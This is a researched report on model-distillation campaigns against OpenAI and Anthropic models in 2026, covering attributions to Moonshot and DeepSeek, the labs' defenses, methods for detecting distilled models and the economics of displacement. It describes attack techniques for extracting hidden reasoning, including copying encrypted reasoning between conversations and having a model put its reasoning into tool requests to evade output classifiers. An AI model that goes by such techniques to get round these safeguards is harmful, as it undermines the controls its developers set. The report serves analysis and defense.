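The memo was also a piece of lobbying. Its subject was "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", according to Yusuf Mahmood, who cited it in written testimony for an April hearing of the same committee.

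### The July 2026 campaign

The next detailed disclosure, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, appeared on September 30 and concerned Moonshot. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on July 1. The activity grew until July 24 and 25, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fit the same extraction pattern. By July 28, OpenAI had identified 15,000 suspicious users, and it said it stopped the campaign completely that day.

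The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another, where they had a model write it out as readable text. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or access stored conversations. OpenAI called the method novel, though Anthropic had reported earlier in September that DeepSeek and Moonshot recovered Claude's reasoning in much the same way.

Even at its peak, the campaign was small compared with extraction from Claude. The 16,000 requests amount to 8,000 a day, while Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day with Claude between May and July. However, OpenAI counted only requests that fit the extraction pattern, while Anthropic counted all the exchanges it attributed to a lab.

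A few thousand full reasoning traces can also be more useful to a distiller than a much larger number of ordinary answers. If most of the 16,000 requests had succeeded, the operators would have collected nearly as many examples in two days as the smaller data set (about 17,000) in the 2025 experiments on rewritten traces. But 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's defenses, notes that the 16,000 figure counts attempts, not successes. The number of traces the operators obtained is not public.

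Users averaged about four requests each over the two days. In the spring campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over six weeks. An account that sends a handful of requests looks much like an ordinary customer, so OpenAI had to find the campaign through what the accounts had in common. The number of people involved could be higher or lower than the number of users. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes Chinese companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams of developers, and one operator can run many accounts.

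#### The models and the dates

OpenAI described the targets only as "our models", and neither Johnson nor 日本時事新聞 names one. The targets must have been older than Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3. GPT-5.6 Sol is a plausible guess because Moonshot acknowledged in July that Kimi K3 still trailed it.

Most of the campaign also came too late to help Kimi K3. SiliconANGLE reported on July 23 that Moonshot had released the model the week before, so the surge of July 24 and 25 cannot have contributed to it. Only the low-level activity of early July could have contributed, and Moonshot would have had at most two weeks to use that data.

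The traces could have gone into Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October. The Information reported that Moonshot relied heavily on Astra for that model, but if Moonshot kept traces from July, it may have trained K3.1 Pro on output from older OpenAI models as well as from Astra. A source who knew only that Moonshot had used "OpenAI data" might not have known which model it came from.

OpenAI shut the campaign down 34 days before Anthropic introduced preserved thinking and 37 days before Astra's release, so neither event can have caused the campaign. Anthropic's reasoning classifier for Fable 5 came earlier, on June 9, but distillers could still extract reasoning from other Claude models after that.

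### The attribution to Moonshot

OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was related. Johnson doesn't give the cluster's size, so it could have included most of the 15,000 users or only a few hundred. Headlines that attributed the whole campaign to Moonshot went further than OpenAI did.

The individuals' link to Moonshot is also unclear. Johnson describes them as working on behalf of the company, while 日本時事新聞 calls them people connected with it. Either phrase could describe an employee, a contractor or a data supplier. Their role would be important in judging whether Moonshot's managers had ordered the campaign, though it would make little difference to the training of the company's models if the data reached it.

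OpenAI published no technical evidence for the attribution and did not explain its reasoning. It told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons". The caution is understandable, because an operator who learns which detail exposed the accounts can change it next time. Anthropic faced the same problem in February but still disclosed what kind of evidence it had, saying that request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders could not check that claim either.

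OpenAI's attribution to Moonshot is more plausible because Anthropic found Moonshot using a similar method during an overlapping period. But the method alone is not enough to identify Moonshot, because Anthropic also found DeepSeek using it, and a reseller could have offered it to several labs.

### Astra's protections at launch

After the July campaign, OpenAI banned the offending accounts, improved its signup and infrastructure controls, and expanded its network monitoring. It also fixed the flaw that let users move encrypted reasoning between conversations. Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability in August, after OpenAI had stopped the campaign, so the weakness may have remained after OpenAI banned the accounts that exploited it.

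Johnson listed these changes on September 30 without dating them, so it is unclear which were in place when Astra came out on September 3. It is also unclear what a new customer had to do to pass the signup controls. In the first days, access was limited to selected organizations, so a distiller could not have reached the model just by opening new accounts.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report dated the same day, includes tests of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. These tests are only indirectly relevant, because a model that reliably refuses dangerous requests can still reveal how it reasoned about a harmless one.

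The best evidence about Astra's resistance to extraction came on November 20, in OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*. OpenAI had six AI models act as attackers, which adapted to the target's responses and saw only what an outside user would see. According to 日本時事新聞, attacks that sought the reasoning behind answers to earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against Astra with its original safeguards. Attacks that sought the reasoning on the current prompt succeeded 22.9 percent of the time.

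Although OpenAI hid Astra's reasoning and showed users only summaries, a capable attacker could often get the full text. This makes The Information's report more credible because it removes one reason to doubt that distillers could have obtained useful reasoning from Astra within six or seven weeks, though it does not show that they did. The test measured how the model and its safeguards held up against prompts, but a real distiller would also have had to get accounts and keep them open.

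#### What the full traces could teach

OpenAI also tested how much a student model gains from training on the full reasoning of an "Astra-class" teacher. The teacher worked on programming and defensive security tasks. OpenAI trained one copy of the student on summaries of the teacher's reasoning and another on the full traces, then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning. The scores below, from 日本時事新聞, are for two cybersecurity benchmarks. One, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers.

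| Benchmark and stage | Reasoning limit at test time | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | Highest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | Highest (about 520,000 weighted tokens) | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench, after | About 16,000 weighted tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | Highest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
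| SEC-bench Pro, after | Highest (about 520,000 weighted tokens) | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With plenty of room to reason, the student trained on full traces did better on both benchmarks. Its lead of 8 to 10 points after reinforcement learning is close to the 8.6 points Anthropic found on ordinary software repairs. Like Anthropic's result, this one doesn't show how much training on summaries helped, because 日本時事新聞 doesn't give the student's score before training.

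The summaries were still useful. On SEC-bench Pro, the score of the student trained on them rose from 1.5 to 30.6 percent after the light reinforcement learning, and the gap between the two students shrank from 11.8 to 7.8 points. On ExploitBench, however, the gap widened from 6.4 to 9.8 points. A lab with its own reinforcement learning program could therefore make up part of the loss on some tasks.

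When OpenAI limited the student models to about 16,000 weighted tokens, the one trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench than the one trained on full traces. The latter may have learned to reason at length and reached the limit before finishing, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm this. Full traces are thus most valuable to a lab that can let its model think for a long time. OpenAI said it would continue the experiments with other students and training procedures.

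### GPT-6.2 and the comparison with Anthropic

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 with stronger protections. In the same extraction tests, the success rate fell from 54.0 to 0.2 percent for earlier prompts and from 22.9 to 0.9 percent for the current prompt.

OpenAI used attacks that had worked in the past to train the new model to recognize and refuse attempts to extract its reasoning, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier checks what users send, and another checks what the model produces. The second also checks the values the model passes to outside tools, such as the text of a search query, because a distiller could otherwise have the model put its reasoning in a tool request and keep it out of the visible answer.

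The API now also drops the reasoning that follows an edited message, as O'Shei notes. Anthropic had introduced essentially the same protection, called preserved thinking, eleven weeks earlier.

| Protection | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning shown to users | Summary | Summary |
| Reasoning tied to the earlier conversation | With GPT-6.2, November 17 | For new accounts from August 31, starting with Fable 5.1; for all accounts with Fable 5.2 in November |
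| Effect of editing an earlier message | API drops the later reasoning | API returns an error, unless the developer chooses to have it drop the reasoning |
| Older, less protected models reading a newer model's reasoning | Blocked with GPT-6.2 | Mostly blocked, before August 31 |
| Classifiers | Separate checks on requests and outputs, including values sent to tools | A small classifier screens every exchange and a larger one reviews what it flags |
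| Published measure of success | Share of test attacks that succeed | Estimated reasoning tokens extracted by distillers |
| Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | No figure | Below 0.1% |
| Account bans | Thousands to tens of thousands a week | Tens of thousands in total by mid-October |

So for most of September and October, Anthropic had a protection for its newest models, at least on new accounts, that OpenAI had not yet introduced. The comparison is missing more than the false positive rate. 日本時事新聞 does not report whether OpenAI charges for blocked requests, as Anthropic has done since September 24, or exempts any older accounts from the new rule. Ban counts are also a poor guide to which company is stricter, because they depend on how many fraudulent accounts each one attracts.

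Anthropic's measure of success is an estimate about real distillers, and it can miss any extraction that Anthropic fails to recognize. OpenAI ran every attack in its test, so it knows each outcome. But the test doesn't cover methods that none of its six attackers tried, and the success rate doesn't measure how much reasoning real distillers were taking from Astra.

OpenAI's test also compares two different models with two different sets of safeguards, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. The measures aimed specifically at extraction probably account for most of the difference. A general improvement in the model's resistance to manipulation seems an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released with the model and quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI observed "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and adjusted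 how the models refuse high-risk requests.

Low success rates would not necessarily stop a very large campaign. Collecting 16,000 traces would take about 30,000 attacks at a success rate of 54 percent and 8 million at 0.2 percent. On the current prompt, where GPT-6.2 Astra is weaker, it would take about 1.8 million attacks. DeepSeek had roughly that many exchanges with Claude every two days in July. Each attack might require several requests, however, and a distiller that failed 99 times out of 100 would give OpenAI many chances to detect and ban its accounts.

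#### Costs and new rules for customers

Like Anthropic's rule, OpenAI's change affects developers whose software edits earlier parts of a conversation. With GPT-6.2, editing them can make the model work through the problem again, which costs more, takes longer and may produce a worse answer. Anthropic's error message alerts developers immediately, whereas an OpenAI customer might first notice a higher bill. OpenAI recommends adding new messages at the end of a conversation and offers a compaction feature that preserves the reasoning that follows.

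On November 20, OpenAI also put revised usage policies into effect. They ban attempts to extract protected reasoning and forbid customers to use its models to build a substitute for them. The second ban covers using the models to write training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data, even on someone else's behalf. Hiding the reasoning does little to prevent these uses.

Companies now need OpenAI's advance approval to give third parties direct access to its models, but not to offer apps with a feature built on one. The policy gives OpenAI a simple reason to cut off an unapproved reseller without first proving that one of the reseller's customers was distilling, though it will not deter a proxy service that already uses false identities.

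### OpenAI's statements since the October report

The November 20 statement is OpenAI's most substantial public response to distillation since The Information's article of October 28. By then, the company had begun applying some of the improved protections to GPT-6 Astra as well, which may help explain why Reuters' source found OpenAI's models harder to distill by late November.

In 日本時事新聞's detailed account of the statement, OpenAI does not confirm that DeepSeek or Moonshot trained on Astra. Where it named the two companies, it repeated its earlier findings about DeepSeek's conduct, described in the February memo, and Moonshot's link to the campaign disclosed in September. OpenAI's own accusation against DeepSeek therefore came eight months before the release of V4.1-Flash 1017.

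OpenAI disclosed that the number of accounts it acted against had risen sharply over the summer, to between several thousand and tens of thousands a week. Either distillers had become more active or OpenAI had become better at finding them. Much of the increase came before Astra was available.

OpenAI also said it would soon publish details of another campaign it had recently stopped. If that campaign targeted Astra, the disclosure could provide the first official figures on extraction from the model.

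## Evidence in the Chinese models themselves

DeepSeek and Moonshot release open-weight models, so researchers without access to any lab's account records can run them, read their answers and measure the probability they assign to a given text. A model that learned from Claude or GPT may have kept some of that model's habits. Published tests have found a strong resemblance between Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Claude. But none has compared the writing of K3 with that of K3.1 Pro, or DeepSeek's September version of V4.1-Flash with its October update, so they can't show whether either lab moved from Claude to GPT.

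### How the tests work

The simplest test compares wording. A researcher gives several models the same prompts and counts the phrases their answers share, or has another model rate how similar the answers are. But two good answers to the same question overlap even when the models are unrelated. For models that use software tools, *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by counting only optional steps. Every model that cancels a flight has to call the cancellation tool, but only some look up the reservation first to double-check. Models that keep making the same optional choices are more likely to have learned from the same source.

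Another test is whether a model identifies itself as a competitor's product. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) describes an automated version, which generates prompts meant to get past a model's trained self-description and flags answers that contradict the facts about the model. In March, *The Identity Crisis* (China-US Focus, 2026) discussed Kimi introducing itself as Claude. This is weak evidence of distillation. Kimi could have picked up the phrase from web pages that quote Claude, or from standing instructions in software written for Claude, which call the model by that name. According to Anthropic, Moonshot also secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, and in those cases the answer would have been correct.

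Shared oddities are better evidence than shared correct answers, because they have fewer possible sources. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's older reasoning models o1 and o3 use unusual characters, outside the basic English set, far more often than other models do, and that models trained on their outputs keep the habit. This habit is a sign of o1 or o3, though, and nobody has published an equivalent for Astra.

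#### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Rawat and colleagues' main method needs an earlier version of the suspected student. It measures how well each version predicts text written by a possible teacher, then scores the improvement:

score = −(loss of the later version − loss of the earlier version)

In distillation, a student model learns by minimizing its loss, averaged over the tokens of the teacher's text. A lower loss means the student predicts that text better. In this invented example, a researcher tests whether a new model learned from Claude or Astra.

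| Source of the text | Loss, earlier version | Loss, later version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Astra | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.20 |

The model's predictions of Astra's text improved four times as much between versions as its predictions of Claude's text, which points to Astra as the new teacher. The later version still predicts Claude's text better than Astra's, so a researcher who looked only at that version would pick Claude.

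Rawat and colleagues tested the method on 19 small student models they had trained, each with four possible teachers, and it identified the right teacher every time. Using raw probabilities without the earlier version identified the right teacher for only two of the 19, fewer than the five or so expected from guessing. They conclude that a model was distilled only if the top candidate beats the runner-up by more than a threshold set on known cases. The result must also be statistically significant at the 5 percent level on two separate sets of prompts, and the top candidate must be the same on both.

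This would be a good way to check The Information's report, with K3 as the earlier version and K3.1 Pro as the later one. The result might be unclear, because the method assumes a single teacher in the last stage of training and Moonshot may have used several. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, but the code is public, so others could run it.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained one group of models on a teacher's reasoning and another group without it, then checked which group a suspect model resembled. The test caught every distilled suspect at a significance level of 2 percent, but the suspects had only 3 billion parameters. The test also requires the teacher's reasoning traces. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have a full supply of these for Claude and Astra, so they would have to run the test themselves or give an auditor access.

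### Results for Kimi and DeepSeek

In their April paper, Yang and colleagues compared 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. They scored each model's optional steps, the order in which it used tools and how it reused the results. Kimi K2 in its reasoning mode scored 82.7 percent, almost the same as Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 at 83.0 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 76.1 percent.

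The other results make this less striking. Without its reasoning mode, Kimi K2 scored 77.9 percent, below OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at 79.5 percent. DeepSeek's models without extended reasoning moved somewhat closer to Claude, from 71.5 percent for the March 2025 version of V3 to 75.1 percent for V3.1, but also stayed below GPT-4.1. The measure does respond to distillation. When Yang and colleagues trained a student model, its similarity score rose for its teacher and fell for another model. But their comparison of the 18 models measured only resemblance to Claude, so it can't show whether any of them was closer to GPT.

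A larger study of writing style, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), appeared on December 1. The researchers had 34 models each write roughly 75 stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Other AI models then guessed which company had made the model that wrote each text, without a list of candidates. The table shows the share of texts that three of the guessing models traced to the right company.

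| Writer | Release | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, updated version | September 2025 | 57% | 3% | 3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 93% | 51% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 77% | 29% | 8% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 67% | 59% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | September 2026 | 15% | 9% | 0% |

All three attributed at least 89 percent of K3's texts to Claude. They may have defaulted to a familiar name, as they often do, because their training data didn't include K3, which came out after Fable 5.2's data ended in June. Across the whole collection, Fable 5.2 was right only 51 percent of the time when it named Anthropic. Opus 5.5 and Argon had also attributed most of the older Kimi K2's texts to Claude, though they found far fewer of Claude's traits in them.

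Desai and colleagues therefore ran a check that did not rely on an AI model's judgment. They compared how often each writer used the 150 most common words, along with 16 features such as dashes and sentence length. K3's nearest neighbor was a Claude model in all three kinds of writing. Recent models from many labs share a dense style, so they also removed the effect of six measures of density. About half of K3's shift toward Claude disappeared, but its nearest neighbor was still a Claude model.

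K3's prose resembles Claude's, and the change from K2.6 was abrupt. This fits Anthropic's account of Moonshot's activity between May and July. It does not confirm the government's more specific claim that K3 learned from Claude Fable 5, because the style tests identify a model's family much more reliably than its version. Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for only one of the 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

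#### A shift from Claude to GPT at MiniMax

In the study, MiniMax's style did move from Claude's to GPT's. The three AI judges attributed MiniMax M2.5, released in February, mostly to Claude, and M3, released on June 1, nearly always to GPT. The word counts also suggest this shift.

The dates do not fit the reported shift to Astra. M3 came out three months before both Astra and preserved thinking, and eight days before Fable 5 launched with its reasoning classifier. Anthropic's account bans in February could have pushed MiniMax toward GPT, as could a preference for OpenAI's newer models. Desai and colleagues cite the September federal advisory for the claim that MiniMax distilled GPT-5 as well as Claude, but SecureWorld's summary of the advisory does not include that claim.

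M3's results also show that a model's closest match is not necessarily the model it was distilled from. In news and opinion pieces, the closest model to M3 was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released five weeks after M3. Public access to Sol can't have contributed to M3, so the match is at most evidence that M3 learned from earlier GPT models with a similar style.

### Why resemblance can mislead

A lab can train on Claude's text by accident, because people post American models' answers online and developers collect web pages for pretraining. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that independently developed models can look related because they trained on similar data, and gives the example of two medical models. Web text is a less convincing explanation for K3, because the amount of Claude text online presumably grew gradually, while Kimi's style changed sharply between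 April and July.

Distilled data also passes from one lab to another. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* reported that the American lab Thinking Machines used outputs from Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune its Inkling model. If K2.5 had been trained on Claude's outputs, Inkling could have picked up some of Claude's traits. DeepSeek could likewise acquire Astra's traits by training on the outputs of another lab's open model that had itself been trained on Astra's. Someone testing the finished DeepSeek model might then correctly detect Astra's influence but wrongly conclude that DeepSeek had extracted the data.

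A model's style also depends on the conversation it is continuing. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) tested this by switching models partway through a conversation. A detector based on word patterns could tell DeepSeek from Claude Sonnet 87 percent of the time when DeepSeek had written its own side of the conversation, but only 45 percent of the time when DeepSeek took over a conversation that Sonnet had started. With a neural detector, the drop was smaller, from 97 to 72 percent. Fresh prompts avoid this problem, but a company could still be forwarding requests to someone else's model. Yang and colleagues used the companies' own APIs, which leaves that possibility open. Researchers can be more certain that Kimi wrote an answer if they run the downloaded weights themselves.

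The tests can also miss distillation. Anthropic said Alibaba used Claude's outputs for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, yet Fable 5.2 recognized 89 percent of texts by Qwen3.6 27B as Alibaba's. Alibaba may have used the data for other models of that generation, or later training may have covered up the style. According to The Next Web, the federal advisory accuses Moonshot of taking millions of exchanges from both Claude and GPT since mid-2025, but Fable 5.2 recognized most of the texts by K2.5 and K2.6 as Moonshot's. A model can learn to repair software from another model without picking up its prose style, or pick up the style without learning to program from it, so K3's Claude-like prose is weak evidence of where its programming ability came from.

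### How much distillation contributes

The federal agencies make the strongest claim, that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. Caixin Global reported that they also called DeepSeek's claim to have needed very little computing power for R1 false, because it had used distilled data. If DeepSeek trained on text from American models, its figure would leave out the computing used to produce that text, but it could still be accurate for the computing DeepSeek did itself.

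Just Security cites a Brookings Institution observation that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese labs come close to American performance with far less computing power. It puts the American share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. Those national totals don't show how much computing power went into a particular model. According to Fortune (2026), Moonshot had not said what hardware it used to build K3. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much of K3's performance needs an explanation other than computing power.

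Anthropic has been less precise about the size of the benefit than about the number of exchanges. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Fox News in February that the Chinese labs' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not quantify them precisely. Doing so would require knowing how the same models would have performed without Claude's data.

Lambert argued in Interconnects that distillation was useful but not crucial to the Chinese labs' later stages of training. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect and thought they were probably the work of a small team. But he allowed that a lab without its own training process for a particular skill can improve a great deal by collecting examples from the best model.

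Florian Brand, a research engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, went further and told MarketWatch that concerns about distillation were largely overblown and that it takes place during a small part of training. But that part can still matter, because fine-tuning sets the starting point for reinforcement learning.

The published description of K3 supports Lambert's emphasis on the labs' own work. According to *Kimi K3*, a set of third-party notes on Moonshot's technical report, the company first fine-tuned the model on examples. It then used reinforcement learning to train nine expert versions for different subjects and levels of reasoning effort. Finally, it combined their skills through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and the expert versions act as teachers, guiding its training with the probabilities they assign to each token. Claude could not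 have been a teacher at this stage through its ordinary API, which withholds those probabilities.

Claude's outputs could still have entered at the two earlier stages, as the federal agencies alleged. Moonshot would have had little reason to disclose this in a technical report, so the description limits where Claude's outputs could have been used but doesn't rule out their use.

Part of Lambert's case is also out of date, because he was writing about the February figures. DeepSeek's July campaign produced about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks, which is hard to dismiss as a side project. His point about reinforcement learning still holds, because a lab has to generate its own model's attempts however much text it collects from Claude. The evidence suggests that distillation can save a lab months of work on particular skills, but nobody has published a measurement that would justify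 calling it the core of a whole model.

#### Performance after the defenses

K3's success is inconclusive evidence because Moonshot trained the model before most of Anthropic's defenses were in place. The Next Web reported that K3 reached the top of Arena's website-coding leaderboard within 24 hours of its release. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz objected to Axios treating an Arena result as proof that America had lost its lead. K3 scored 44 points and GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on a broader index from the testing company Artificial Analysis in September, though Astra was seven weeks newer.

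The October models are a better test, though still a weak one. Desai and colleagues ran both on a separate task, in which a model judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text and which of the two came up with its ideas. DeepSeek's October update got both answers right for 61.4 percent of 860 documents, compared with 64.1 percent for the September version. K3.1 Pro reached 73.3 percent, the best result of any open-weight model but well below the best American models. If DeepSeek trained its update on Astra's outputs, that did not improve its score on this task. But the task is narrow, and DeepSeek may have been trying to improve something else.

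The labs' results in October would not show whether they depended on Claude. If their models improved greatly, the labs could still have been using Claude answers saved in the summer, and The Information reported that they had Astra's as well. If the results were poor, reinforcement learning could have gone badly. The effect of losing access should become clearer over several releases, as the saved data ages and the American models improve. Even then, the American rules on overseas data centers that took effect in November will make it harder to tell whether the labs lack distilled data or computing power.

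## Whether defenses at one lab push extraction to another

If Anthropic's defenses cut extraction from Claude by 90 percent but Chinese labs then collected the same amount of data from OpenAI, the labs would have lost little. Criminologists have studied this problem for decades, for example by investigating whether car thieves stop stealing or move to the next street when a town installs cameras in one car park.

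Anthropic's case against distillation depends on the total amount of extraction. Anthropic warned in October that distilled models without strong safeguards could cause significant harm in biology and cybersecurity. A model trained on Astra's outputs instead of Claude's could do much the same harm. Commercially, though, Anthropic gains even if all the extraction moves elsewhere, because its models become harder to copy while a competitor's do not.

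### Measuring displacement

Displacement is a rise in extraction at one provider caused by stronger defenses at another. As a share of what the defense prevented, it is:

displacement = rise at other providers caused by the defense ÷ fall at the defended provider caused by the defense

In an invented example, distillers take 100 units of data a month from Claude. Anthropic introduces a defense that cuts this to 10, and extraction from other providers rises by 40 as a result. Displacement is 40 ÷ 90, or 44 percent, and total extraction falls by 50 units. The table shows this case and three others, all with the same drop in extraction from Claude.

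| Outcome | Change at other providers | Displacement | Change in total extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full displacement | +90 | 100% | None |
| Partial displacement | +40 | 44% | −50 |
| Zero displacement | None | 0% | −90 |
| Other providers benefit too | −20 | −22% | −110 |

When protecting one target also reduces crime against others, criminologists call it a diffusion of benefits. This could happen in distillation because the same proxy services resell several companies' models. If Anthropic traces a group of fraudulent accounts and shares their payment details, OpenAI may find accounts run by the same people. Semafor, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect distillation attempts.

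A distiller may also need two companies' models for the same job. Zhipu had another American lab's model solve hacking exercises and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. If Anthropic had blocked the grading, the other model's answers would have been less useful to Zhipu, and it might have collected fewer of them.

The hardest part of the calculation is deciding which changes the defense caused. Suppose OpenAI releases a strong model in the same month, and extraction would have fallen to 80 at Claude and risen by 30 elsewhere even without the defense. The defense then accounts for a fall of 70 at Claude and a rise of 10 elsewhere, so displacement is 14 percent instead of 44, although the monthly totals are the same.

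The result also depends on the unit of measurement. If a unit of Astra's reasoning improved a student model twice as much as a unit of Claude's, 40 units from Astra would replace 80 of the 90 lost units. Measured by training value, displacement would be 89 percent.

Nobody outside the companies can calculate from the published figures how much distillation moved from Claude to Astra. Anthropic reported the fall in distillation of Claude as a percentage, without giving the starting amount. OpenAI has published how often test attacks on Astra succeeded and how many accounts it acted against, but not how much data distillers took.

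### When a distiller moves and when it stops

A simple model shows when a defense moves extraction elsewhere and when it ends it. Suppose a distiller wants to buy a batch of reasoning traces and compares the providers by this sum:

net benefit = V × (1 − r) − p

V is the value of the batch for training, r is the risk that the provider cuts the distiller off before it gets the batch, and p is the price, which the distiller pays even if it is cut off. The distiller chooses the provider with the highest net benefit, unless it would do better by generating its own training data.

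In the invented figures below, a batch from Claude is worth $100,000, one from OpenAI $90,000 and one from Google $70,000. A batch costs $30,000 from Claude or OpenAI and $20,000 from Google. The risk of being cut off starts at 10 percent for Claude and 20 percent for the other two. The lab's own data has a net benefit of $10,000. The table gives net benefits in thousands of dollars.

| Situation | Claude | OpenAI | Google | Own data | Distiller's choice |
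|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 42 | 36 | 10 | Claude |
| Claude's risk rises to 25% | 45 | 42 | 36 | 10 | Claude |
| Claude's risk rises to 90% | −20 | 42 | 36 | 10 | OpenAI |
| Claude's and OpenAI's risks rise to 90% | −20 | −21 | 36 | 10 | Google |
| All three risks rise to 90% | −20 | −21 | −13 | 10 | Own data |
| OpenAI releases a better model, worth 120; no new defenses | 60 | 66 | 36 | 10 | OpenAI |

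The distiller keeps using Claude when Anthropic's defense is mild and switches to OpenAI when it is strong. Extraction ends only when the distiller would do better with its own data than with any provider. The distiller also switches to OpenAI in the last row, where Anthropic has done nothing, so the switch alone doesn't show why it happened.

A defense can reduce the distiller's net benefit even when all the extraction moves to another lab. In the third row, the net benefit falls from 60 to 42 because the replacement traces are worth less and are riskier to collect.

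How much a lab loses when it is cut off from one company's model depends on how well another company's model can substitute for it. In February, Anthropic wrote that the three labs it accused had targeted "Claude's most differentiated capabilities". If Claude was far ahead at a skill, a lab that lost access might have given up on extracting that skill instead of moving to another model. As competing models catch up, more of the extraction is likely to move to them.

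Real labs switch less completely than the labs in the model. A real lab can use several teachers, and each additional solution to a programming problem is worth less to it as it collects more. A lab that already takes as much from OpenAI as it finds worthwhile might take somewhat more after losing Claude, but not necessarily twice as much. Partial displacement is therefore more likely than it appears from the table.

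The price may also matter less than in the table, because some proxy services pay with stolen cards. If Claude cost nothing, it would still be worth 10 even if the lab had a 90 percent risk of being cut off, the same as the lab's own data.

### Evidence from crime and terrorism

#### Local crime prevention

The criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a crime harder to commit in a particular setting, such as better locks, lighting or cameras. The evaluations contained 574 observations of crime beyond a measure's direct target. Some crime appeared to have moved in 26 percent of these observations, and the measure appeared to have reduced crime beyond its target as well in 27 percent.

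The 26 percent is a share of observations, so it does not mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes moved elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers could estimate the overall effect in only 13 of the studies. When crime moved to nearby areas in those studies, it tended to rise there by less than it fell in the protected area.

These results probably understate how readily distillers would switch targets. A burglar who gives up on one street has to find another he knows well enough, and many burglaries are opportunistic. A Chinese AI lab has engineers, money and a continuing need for training data. According to the September federal advisory, some labs also have software that manages access to several providers' models, so they can target OpenAI about as easily as Anthropic.

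Criminologists' method for measuring displacement is more useful here than their averages. In 2003, Bowers and Shane Johnson proposed comparing crime in the protected area, the surrounding area where it might move, and a control area too far away to be affected. The control area shows how crime would probably have changed anyway. For Claude, the control group could be labs that had never relied on its reasoning traces. If they took up Astra as quickly as Claude's former distillers did, the new model's appeal would be the likely reason for the shift.

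#### Car theft

LoJack is a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track a stolen car. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (1998), Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied its spread through American cities and estimated that in central cities, every three cars fitted with the device prevented about one theft a year. Other kinds of crime did not change appreciably.

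Thieves could not tell which cars had the LoJack transmitter, so every car became riskier to steal. Ayres and Levitt calculated that the people who bought LoJack received less than 10 percent of its total benefit. Most of the rest went to other car owners.

Anthropic's main defenses work differently because distillers can see them. A distiller who gets an error message knows that Claude is protected and can try another company. Secretly altering reasoning traces would be closer to LoJack. If distillers knew that some labs were altering traces but could not tell which, they would have to be wary of every lab's outputs.

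The comparison with LoJack is also limited because distillers are harder to punish than car thieves. Police can follow a tracked car to the thief and arrest him, which keeps him from stealing more cars for a while. An American lab that traces a distiller to Beijing can do little more than close the accounts and publish an accusation.

*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Marco Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) examines a case closer to Anthropic's. Ford fitted LoJack to certain new models in some Mexican states but not in others, so thieves could learn which cars to avoid. The risk of theft for the protected cars fell by 48 percent, and additional thefts in states without LoJack offset 18 percent of that reduction. The 18 percent figure is close to the displacement ratio defined above. It might be higher for distillation, since a distiller can switch to another model without traveling.

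#### Hijacking

American airports began screening all passengers in January 1973. *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961–1976* (Landes 1978) counted 11 hijackings over the next four years and estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more without the screening and the increased chance of arrest. But it studied only hijackings, so it doesn't show whether some of the people deterred did something else instead.

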